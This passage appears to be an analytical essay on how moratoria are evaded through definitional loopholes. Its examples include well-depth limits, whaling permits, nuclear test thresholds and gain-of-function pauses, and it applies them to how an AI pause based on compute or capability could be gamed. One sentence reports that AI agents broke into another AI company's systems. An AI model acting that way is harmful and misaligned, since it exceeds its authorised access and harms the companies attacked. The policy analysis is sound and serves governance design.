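# Definitional loopholes in moratoria and how the terms of an AI pause could be gamed

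## How a moratorium defines what must stop

A moratorium suspends an activity, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A law, a treaty, a funding rule or a public promise can create one. Suppose the council of a dry farming valley puts a three-year moratorium on new wells deeper than 50 metres so that the groundwater can recover, but exempts research. One farmer drills twelve wells of 49 metres each. Another drills a 90-metre well, registers it as a station for monitoring the water table, and irrigates an orchard with the water it pumps. After three years the water table is lower than ever, and it would be hard to prove that either farmer broke the rule.

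Both farmers used a definitional loophole, a gap that lets someone do what a rule was meant to stop while staying within its words. In *Evading international law*, the political scientist Buzas (2017) calls this behaviour evasion, which he defines as deliberately following the letter of a law while violating its purpose, to reduce an inconvenient obligation in an arguably legal way. He says scholars of international relations have mostly overlooked it. Evasion can mislead anyone judging whether a moratorium works, because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation. A surveyor checking the valley for unlicensed deep wells would find none and report full compliance.

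### Loophole, violation, opt-out and exit

Whaling provides examples of other ways to continue an activity under a moratorium. One is for a state to opt out, staying in the treaty but openly declaring that the rule does not bind it. The International Whaling Commission, which makes rules for members of a 1946 whaling treaty, voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and the suspension took effect in 1986. Norway objected to it and Iceland holds a reservation against it, so both still hunt commercially, according to *International Whaling Commission*, a page by the US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries.

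Japan took a different route and issued permits under Article VIII of the treaty, which lets governments authorise the killing of whales for scientific research. Critics call that a loophole. Japan later exited the treaty. In a statement printed in the commission's journal, Japan (2020) said its withdrawal would take effect on 30 June 2019 and that it would resume whaling in its own waters the next day. In the decades before the moratorium, Soviet fleets cheated outright. They ignored the treaty's quotas and killed protected species while officials reported false figures. Such violations break the wording of a rule, whether in secret or in the open.

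Secret cheating, opt-outs and loopholes need different remedies. Inspectors and fines work against secret cheating, and diplomatic pressure can work against an opt-out. Neither approach does much about a loophole, because the fault is in the definition itself and the person using it has nothing to hide. An inspector who measures the twelve shallow wells will certify all of them. Blocking one of these routes can also push a government to another. Japan, like Norway, at first objected to the whaling moratorium. It dropped its objection under American pressure and then began its research whaling.

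### The parts of a definition that can give way

Size is the most visible part of the definition. The council set its limit at 50 metres, and the wells that followed were 49 metres deep. Banks got around a time threshold in the same way under the first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against their risks. Banks had to hold capital against credit guarantees lasting more than a year, so they wrote guarantees for 364 days and renewed them as they expired.

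Some rules depend on a result that nobody has seen yet. If the council had banned wells "likely to yield" more than a certain flow, someone would have had to forecast the flow before drilling, and the person with the best information would usually have been the one who wanted to drill. Honest forecasts can also be wrong. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, discusses contingency plans for AI companies, including one for when "the next training run ends up more capable than expected". A rule based on expected capability would have let that run go ahead.

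Purpose is harder to establish than either, since two people can do physically identical things for different reasons. The monitoring well, for example, is physically the same as an irrigation well. Unless someone can check what happens to the water, the exemption depends on what the farmer wrote on the form.

The drafters must also choose what to count. If the council limits the depth of each well, farmers can still drill more wells. If it sets a limit for each farm instead, a family can divide the land among cousins. If it bans a type of drilling rig, someone will find another machine. The choice of unit can determine how much of the activity continues, even though it looks like a clerical detail when the drafters make it.

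A rule also applies only to certain money and certain territory. A condition on council grants binds only the farmers who take them, and the valley's moratorium does not apply beyond the ridge. Governments have deliberately moved activities across such boundaries. In 2001 Britain wanted fewer asylum seekers from the Czech Republic, so it posted immigration officers at Prague airport. The officers refused entry to likely asylum seekers, most of them Roma, before they could board. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country, and these people had not left theirs, so British courts accepted that the arrangement did not breach it.

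Finally, someone has to rule on doubtful cases. Under Article VIII of the whaling treaty, the government that wants the whales killed issues the permit. Other texts name no one to do this. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. The call doesn't specify who would judge whether that consensus exists, or how, so a company and its opponents could each cite a survey of researchers that supports their side.

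### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The council wanted to protect groundwater but regulated the depth of wells. This was reasonable because anyone with a weighted rope can measure a well's depth, while one well's effect on an aquifer takes years to show, and hydrologists will argue about it even then. Most moratoria similarly regulate a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real concern. Diplomats worried about new nuclear weapons limited the yield of test explosions, and officials worried about what drift nets kill have limited the length of the nets. For AI, the usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model, and some laws already use it.

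The trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. A benchmark is useful only while its scores correlate with the ability it was designed to detect. When developers train on data that includes the test questions, or publish only their best results, the score increasingly measures their effort to raise it.

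In the valley, a well's depth used to be a fair guide to how much water it drew, because farmers who wanted more water drilled deeper. That relationship held until the moratorium gave farmers a reason to break it.

How bad the damage gets depends on how the proxy and the goal come apart, and this has a mathematical treatment. Write *G* for the thing people care about, *M* for the measure, and *ξ* for the discrepancy between the two. Now keep only the cases that score above some high cut-off on *M*, and ask what the average value of *G* is among them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the answer turns on the tails of the distributions, that is, on how often extreme values occur:

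- If extreme values of *G* are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually reflects a high *G*, and pushing *M* up remains useful.
- As extreme errors become more common, the top scores owe more and more to error. Among those top cases the correlation between *M* and *G* shrinks towards zero, and further pushing achieves nothing.
- Past that point the average of *G* among the top scorers falls as the cut-off rises, so pushing the measure does active harm.

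A moratorium is harder to get right than this model suggests, because the model assumes that errors are random. A farmer under a depth limit will deliberately look for an arrangement that meets the limit but draws as much water as a deep well, and can hire an engineer and a lawyer to help find it. Still, a proxy that can be gamed is often better than no rule. Twelve shallow wells cost more than one deep one, and a few farmers will decide that the water is not worth the expense.

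A regulator could try to limit risk directly instead of using a proxy such as computing power. AI Futures Project finds rules about computing power attractive because they are "quantitative and verifiable", but calls them imperfect proxies for what it wants, which is lower risk. In the long run, it would prefer a system in which outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, with a legal ceiling of, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. It acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and that a hostile government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked, which is much harder to do with a rule about computing power that applies equally to all. A direct limit on risk would therefore be harder to evade through technical changes, but easier to evade by influencing the assessors.

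### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those numbers, although people disagree about where one run ends and the next begins.

Developing a model usually starts with pre-training, in which the model receives a very large amount of text and other data, split into small pieces called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Post-training follows, with more selective material. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or set it tasks such as programming problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This later training shapes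 much of the model's skill and behaviour. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, whether for a customer or for the company's own staff, and it ordinarily does not change the parameters.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. (Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure for operations per second, which measures speed.) For pre-training, engineers often use a rule of thumb:

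total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who knows nothing about the model can estimate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 17 days for this run. FLOP appeals to a regulator because it can be estimated in these two separate ways before anyone has tested what the model can do.

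FLOP measures the computation that goes into a model rather than the capability that a moratorium is meant to limit. Better data or a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to pass on capability with less computation. Inference can also contribute to training, since the text a model generates can become training data for its successor.

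### Where the idea of an AI pause stands

As of December 2026, AI companies favour the word "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Both companies endorsed the statement, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It did not call for an immediate slowdown, and Peter Wildeford of the AI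 Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did call for slowing down, because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination, but he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI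 first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Companies did declare some limited pauses of their own during 2026.

The objections to Amodei's plan concern parts of the definition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would decide, and notes that Amodei, who is proposing the speed limit, runs the company that is winning the race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants a complete stop. Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, a period Häggström finds absurdly short. But a longer period would still depend on what "advances the frontier" means and on which research counts as aimed at improving capabilities.

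Pacing is harder to define than a pause. AI Futures Project takes it to mean controlling how soon developers, in one country or across the world, build AIs "above a specified capability level", which requires someone to choose the level and find a way to measure it. For a temporary full pause, the group suggests a much simpler rule, that companies use all their computing power on inference for outside customers. An auditor enforcing that rule would have to distinguish outside customers' work from everything else the company's computers do, but would not need to know how capable any of the models were.

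## How small an explosion counts as a nuclear test

Engineers express the yield of a nuclear explosion as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT. Governments have agreed or declared several limits on nuclear testing since 1958, and most of them raised the question of how small a yield must be for an explosion not to count as a test. At different times officials have answered 150 kilotons, 100 pounds, one pound and zero, and the limit of zero also required interpretation.

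### Secret experiments during the first moratorium

The United States suspended nuclear weapon tests on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined after two more tests in November. American officials had no policy on very small experiments, but they needed one within a year because designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had found a possible safety fault in warheads already in service.

A warhead contains conventional explosive that compresses plutonium or uranium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. If an accident sets off that explosive at a single point, there should be no nuclear yield. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers warned that several models might fail this requirement. The usual way to find out was a nuclear test, which the moratorium ruled out. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), laboratory staff instead put real explosive around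 so little nuclear material that no chain reaction could occur, and set it off. They repeated this with slightly more material each time, until their instruments detected the beginnings of a reaction. From that they could work out how the complete warhead would behave in an accident.

The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission promised President Eisenhower that no yield would exceed the equivalent of one pound of high explosive. On 31 December 1959 the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, received word that the president had approved and that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The first shot took place underground at Los Alamos on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35 in all, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. In the first few months the largest nuclear yield equalled about a thousandth of a pound of explosive,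 or half a gram. The largest Los Alamos shot, in June 1961, reached four-tenths of a pound.

Officials had several grounds for saying that these experiments were not tests. The yields were tiny, the purpose was safety, and Eisenhower had said publicly that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue during the suspension. Thorn and Westervelt note that there had also never been an official definition of a nuclear explosion. They suggest defining it as a release of nuclear energy at least comparable, gram for gram, to that of high explosive, and the experiments fell far below that level. Herbert Scoville, a prominent opponent of testing, later agreed that they were not bomb tests "because there was no nuclear yield", although some of them did produce a small yield.

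The safety case for the experiments was good. They confirmed a fault in one warhead, and the military refitted it with a safer design. When a B-52 crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the explosive in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. By Thorn and Westervelt's estimate, the original design would have made a significant nuclear explosion over 1,000 times more likely. Their account isn't neutral, because they were writing for the laboratory that ran the programme and their main lesson was that a test ban is dangerous for a country that relies on nuclear weapons.

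The exemption also covered more than safety. Los Alamos used the same technique to collect general data on how its nuclear materials behave under compression, and the work preserved some of the skills that the laboratory needed when full testing resumed. The programme was secret. Officials prepared an announcement in case they needed one, but hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the work until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, described it in a memoir in 1976. Bradbury had insisted that his staff be confident the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy", but the Soviet government had no chance to judge that. It openly ended the moratorium by resuming full-scale tests on 1 September 1961.

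While negotiating a complete test ban in the late 1970s, President Carter's administration decided, after long internal argument, that the ban should permit such experiments up to 100 pounds instead of the earlier one-pound limit. The new limit was 250 times the yield of the largest Los Alamos shot.

### Radioactive debris under the 1963 treaty

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions of any size in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left underground explosions legal because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025). Protests over the health effects of testing had helped bring about the treaty, but the nuclear powers went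 on developing weapons underground, as Hall's *30 years later* (2026) points out.

The treaty allows underground explosions only if they do not cause radioactive debris "to be present" outside the country that conducts them. It gives no minimum amount, and a sensitive air filter can catch traces thousands of kilometres away. In January 1965 a Soviet explosion of about 140 kilotons in Kazakhstan blew out a crater, and instruments picked up radioactive material over Japan. When the United States asked about it, the Soviet government replied that too little had escaped for any to have fallen abroad.

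The dispute was partly about language. The Russian text, which has equal legal force, covers radioactive fallout that lands outside the country, while the English text also covers debris that only drifts through the air there. American underground explosions leaked too. In the 1980s the Reagan administration formally called the Soviet leaks a violation, but neither side left the treaty over them. Read literally, the English text allowed no debris to leave the country, but both governments tolerated some leakage for decades.

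### Measuring 150 kilotons from another continent

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The limit stopped the largest tests but still let weapon designers test devices with up to ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments agreed to respect the limit from March 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. Much of the delay came from a dispute about how to measure yields.

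A seismologist in another country cannot observe the yield directly and has to infer it from the magnitude of the seismic waves. In hard rock at the American test site in Nevada, the magnitude *m* and the yield *Y* in kilotons follow roughly this relation:

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

At the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan the relation is closer to this:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The Earth's upper mantle is hotter beneath Nevada than beneath the Soviet test site and absorbs more of the seismic waves, so an explosion in Nevada looks weaker from a distance. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have produced a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would have converted that magnitude to a yield of about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

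American analysts knew a correction was needed but disagreed about its size, and for years the official one was too small. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many academic seismologists thought the same readings were consistent with compliance. The treaty stalled in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon writes in *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of Arms Control Wonk articles. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, with sensors in the ground close to the bomb. A 1990 protocol gave each country the right to measure the other's larger tests in this way, and the Senate approved the treaty that year.

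Even an honest government could exceed the limit by accident, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The two sides therefore recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. They didn't say how large a slight breach could be, and seismic estimates were too rough to show from outside whether a breach was slight. With the Kazakhstan formula, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of nearly two. The understanding was sensible, but it also gave laboratories less reason to stay well below 150 kilotons.

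### "Peaceful" nuclear explosions

The 1974 limit applied to weapon tests. Both governments also had programmes for using nuclear explosions in civil engineering, to dig canals and harbours or to release natural gas. The American programme was called Plowshare, and its closeness to weapons work was fairly open. *Physics Today* published a description of it, *Plowshare* (Lombard, 1961), just after President Kennedy had ordered underground tests to resume, and introduced the article as a discussion of "some of the forms such testing may take".

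On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The 1963 treaty, which India had joined, allowed underground explosions, and India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on India's promise of peaceful use. India said it had kept the promise because it was exploring uses such as mining. Canada rejected this argument and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Measuring the explosion could not have shown whether it was peaceful, because a device that can move a hillside can also destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

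The United States and the Soviet Union closed this gap with their bilateral Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which limits any single civil explosion to the same 150 kilotons. This removed most of the advantage of relabelling a large weapon test as a civil one. But digging a canal requires a row of charges that explode almost together, so the negotiators also needed a rule for groups of explosions.

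They defined a group as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at points that can be linked by a chain of straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. No charge may exceed 150 kilotons. If the group's total exceeds 150 kilotons, the other country must be able to identify and measure each charge separately, which in practice means sending observers. The total may never exceed 1,500 kilotons.

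| Planned group | Total yield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 charges of 30 kilotons | 150 kilotons | Legal |
| 10 charges of 140 kilotons | 1,400 kilotons | Legal if the other side can measure each charge |
| 11 charges of 140 kilotons | 1,540 kilotons | Illegal, because the total is too high |
| 2 charges of 160 kilotons | 320 kilotons | Illegal, because each charge is too large |

Measuring each charge matters because two 140-kiloton explosions a fraction of a second apart can look like a single 280-kiloton explosion on a distant seismograph. Without observers, a government could have fired one illegal charge and reported it as two legal ones.

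An engineer with 11 charges of 140 kilotons could get around the group limit by waiting six seconds after the fifth. The charges would then count as two groups, of 700 and 840 kilotons, and both could be legal. A weapon designer would gain little from this, because the observers would still measure every charge. A limit on AI training would raise a similar problem about when to add separate runs together.

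### Zero yield in the 1996 treaty

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in 1994. The finished text prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The words "any other nuclear explosion" address India's argument of 1974 by banning civil explosions as well as military ones. But the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and Goldblat (2021) explains that this led to a controversy during the negotiations over whether it should cover hydronuclear experiments like those of 1960. Everyone who wanted an exception described it as small, but some meant a few kilograms of explosive and others meant several hundred tons, which is more than some battlefield nuclear weapons yield.

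Each nuclear power in effect proposed a definition that suited its own laboratories. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, recorded their positions. The United States proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms, Britain would accept 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia wanted up to 10 tons, and France reportedly favoured 100 to 300 tons. The French upper figure was more than 150,000 times the American one. Other delegations distrusted even the American limit, because they believed the United States had instruments good enough to learn a lot about weapon design from a 1.8-kilogram experiment. China officially opposed any threshold and wanted to prohibit any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy". This position also served China's own interests, because it feared that it lacked the technology for experiments on such a small scale.

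France upset the bargaining in 1995 by announcing a last series of tests in the Pacific, which caused an international outcry. In August France said that it would support a ban without a threshold, though it was unclear at first whether that meant zero yield or a limit of a few kilograms. President Clinton then chose zero yield. Backing down would have looked foolish, in the Acronym Institute's view, and France confirmed on 16 August that it too meant zero. Britain followed on 14 September. In October Clinton announced, with President Yeltsin beside him, that they both supported zero yield, but Russia had not yet endorsed it itself.

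A "zero yield" test can still release some nuclear energy. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction is subcritical and dies away. If each causes more than one, the reaction is supercritical and grows. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that the State Department reads the treaty as banning every test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Whether a test is legal therefore depends on whether the reaction grows, not on how much energy it releases. Only a few of the Los Alamos experiments reached criticality, so most of them would probably be legal today. The few that produced a growing reaction would be illegal, even if they released less energy than a firecracker.

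The American government had decided early on that a technical definition in the text was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. A numerical limit would have reopened the dispute over whose experiments it allowed, and would have permitted every explosion below it. China's wording was too broad, because subcritical experiments and civil fusion laboratories also release a little nuclear energy. Leaving the term undefined let the negotiators finish, but the treaty then relied on a shared understanding. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, says that all the main negotiating parties accept the zero-yield reading. However, the Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies report suggesting that Russia and China may consider some hydronuclear experiments permissible. In a 2017 article, Russia's deputy foreign minister and the head of the test-ban organisation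 described the ban as applying "whatever the yield". This is evidence against that suggestion, but it doesn't establish what Russia counts as an explosion.

Subcritical experiments stayed legal because the nuclear powers wanted a way to check ageing warheads without exploding them. The United States had carried out 34 by May 2024, in tunnels at its old Nevada test site, and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The experiments help scientists study how plutonium behaves under shock, and may also give an experienced nuclear power limited insight into more advanced designs. The treaty allows them but forbids slightly supercritical experiments, even though the two may differ by only a small amount of plutonium and look much alike from a satellite or on a distant seismometer.

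### The American charges against Russia and China

The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's on-site inspections are unavailable until it enters into force. Meanwhile, countries that have signed it must not defeat its purpose, and the major powers observe their own moratoria.

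In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard at its Arctic test site. When a reporter asked whether Russia was actually conducting experiments that broke the standard, he answered that it had the capability. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the accusation "a crude provocation". Later American reports drew stronger conclusions but published little more evidence. NIPP (2025), an American think tank that favours renewed testing, quotes a 2022 State Department finding that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the standard, with further details in a classified annex. It also quotes an earlier admission that the United States did not know how many supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019, "if any".

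The charge against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and of hiding its work by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests.

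The public evidence is inconclusive. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, confirmed two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found features that fit an explosion but said an earthquake could also produce them. Decoupling can make a test look even smaller. The best result on record, in salt, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. A factor of 20 to 40 is more likely in hard rock like that at the Chinese site, so a 300-ton test there could look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions of a few tons at a known test site by comparing new signals with old ones, but even a good detection would not show whether the explosion was chemical or nuclear.

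On 30 October 2025, before the charge against China became public, President Trump said that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". What he had ordered depends on what counts as a test. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the plan concerned "non-critical" tests. If he meant subcritical experiments, the United States was already doing them. DiNanno later said that by "equal basis" the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a yield, according to *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026). On that reading, testing on an equal basis could include hydronuclear experiments, which the United States has regarded as illegal since 1995.

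American law would do little to prevent a return to testing. The 1992 statute behind the moratorium prohibited underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", and India conducted one in 1998. Since then, the moratorium has rested on presidential policy. In May 2026 Wright said there was "not a need for explosive testing", but ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the president could still choose it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reports that some Republican Senate offices had been considering language on readiness for "extremely low-yield" explosive tests.

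In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, Taisiya Zakharova (2026) reported for the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Russia says it still observes its own moratorium and would respond if others tested. On 15 November, its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov again said that testing could resume somewhere in the world, according to Moskva 24 (2026).

On 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the kind of hidden test that Washington accuses China of conducting. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the two governments were discussing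 visits to each other's nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association has proposed that the nuclear powers place standard neutron detectors at their old test sites. These could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself, which a distant seismometer cannot.

### How many tests the bans prevented

By the Arms Control Association's count, eight countries carried out 2,056 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017. The yearly totals behind such counts give roughly this pattern:

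| Period | Tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1963 | about 600 | 32 |
| 1964 to 1992 | about 1,430 | 49 |
| 1993 to September 1996 | 13 | 3 to 4 |
| October 1996 to November 2026 | 10 | 0.3 |

These figures depend on definitions too. They exclude the hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961. India announced five explosions in May 1998, but the figures include only two Indian tests for that year, because explosions that go off together at one site count as one test.

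The partial ban of 1963 did not slow testing, because the three parties moved underground and continued. The average rate of testing rose by half over the next three decades. But none of the three tested in the atmosphere again, which was what many of the protesters had wanted. France and China, which had refused to sign, carried out 69 more atmospheric tests. The 1974 limit ended very large tests by the two superpowers but had no visible effect on how many tests they carried out. Moratoria also brought tests forward. The nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958, many just before the suspension began, and France and China hurried through their last ones while diplomats in Geneva were drafting the complete ban.

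Since that ban opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them had signed it. The treaty is not the only reason testing became so rare, since the Cold War had ended and the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped several years earlier. Still, testing has stayed close to zero for three decades despite several severe crises between the nuclear powers, and North Korea's last test was in 2017.

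Even if the American charges are true, a country gains less from the remaining gap than the dispute over it suggests. According to a National Academy of Sciences assessment reproduced by the Arms Control Association, an experienced nuclear power could use a hydronuclear experiment for safety work, or to confirm the design of a crude weapon with a yield of about ten tons. Thorn and Westervelt, who did not favor a test ban, agreed that such experiments contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of the advanced warheads in modern arsenals. A later Academy study concluded that the established powers would probably need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy strategic weapons of a really new type, and that good monitoring would probably detect those tests. By contrast, designers could do most of their useful work below the 150-kiloton limit.

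The weapon states still have what they learned from testing before the ban, and some learned more than others. The United States has data from 1,054 tests, including those held jointly with Britain, and China has data from 45. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that resuming tests would therefore help Russia and China catch up.

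## Which experiments the gain-of-function pauses covered

Officials who want to prevent the creation of a dangerous virus have to act before the experiment, when they can only predict its result, whereas governments can measure a nuclear explosion after it happens, even if they then dispute the reading.

Gain-of-function research, in the broadest sense, gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Most of it is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The controversy is about the small part that makes a virus or bacterium more harmful or better at spreading. Researchers usually do this to find out which natural strains could cause a pandemic, or to prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics fear that a modified pathogen could escape, or that someone could copy the work to cause harm.

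### The researchers' own halt in 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In January 2012, after months of public alarm, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, promised to stop such work for 60 days.

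The signers promised to pause only work on highly pathogenic H5N1 that would lead to viruses more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the existing live ferret viruses. They said they would keep testing how well natural H5N1 strains spread. A team could have done the same work on another strain of bird flu without breaking the promise.

Nobody seems to have exploited that gap. The people bound by the promise had written it themselves, belonged to a small field, and all knew which experiments had caused the trouble. The 60 days grew into a year-long moratorium, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the researchers ended it in January 2013 and that the US government published new rules for such work a month later.

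### "Reasonably anticipated" in the 2014 funding pause

The next pause came from the government, prompted by laboratory accidents. In the summer of 2014, staff at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Neither incident involved gain-of-function experiments, but they raised doubts about whether even good laboratories could contain the pathogens they worked on.

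On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route (U.S. government, 2014). MERS and SARS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. According to official answers to questions about the pause, it covered "any influenza virus", including mild ones.

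Researchers could still study and test naturally occurring strains, unless the tests could reasonably be expected to make a strain more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government encouraged but did not require a halt to projects it had already funded and to research funded by other sources.

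The phrase "reasonably anticipated" refers to what an informed person would expect, whatever the researcher wants. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* missed this, telling Congress that the pause applied where "the intent of the research" was to make a virus more harmful or transmissible. The two tests can lead to different results. A scientist studying how flu escapes a drug may not want to make the virus spread better, but colleagues may think the work is likely to do so.

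Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported at the time that many researchers were unsure how to proceed. When the pause ended, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since let ten continue, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work involved adapting the virus to mice so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs on them. Because mice are mammals, making the virus more harmful to them met the pause's definition, even though the altered virus might be no more harmful to people. The government had expected to finish its review and replace the pause in less than a year, but doing so took more than three years.

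Scientists run experiments to learn something they don't know, so the results are hard to predict. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. A rule that covered only reasonably anticipated results would probably have allowed that project. AI developers have similar trouble predicting a model's capabilities before training.

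A test applied to one project at a time also allows small risks to add up. Suppose experts correctly judge that each of 50 projects has only a 2% chance of producing a more dangerous virus, and approve them all because the result is so unlikely. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one produces such a virus is

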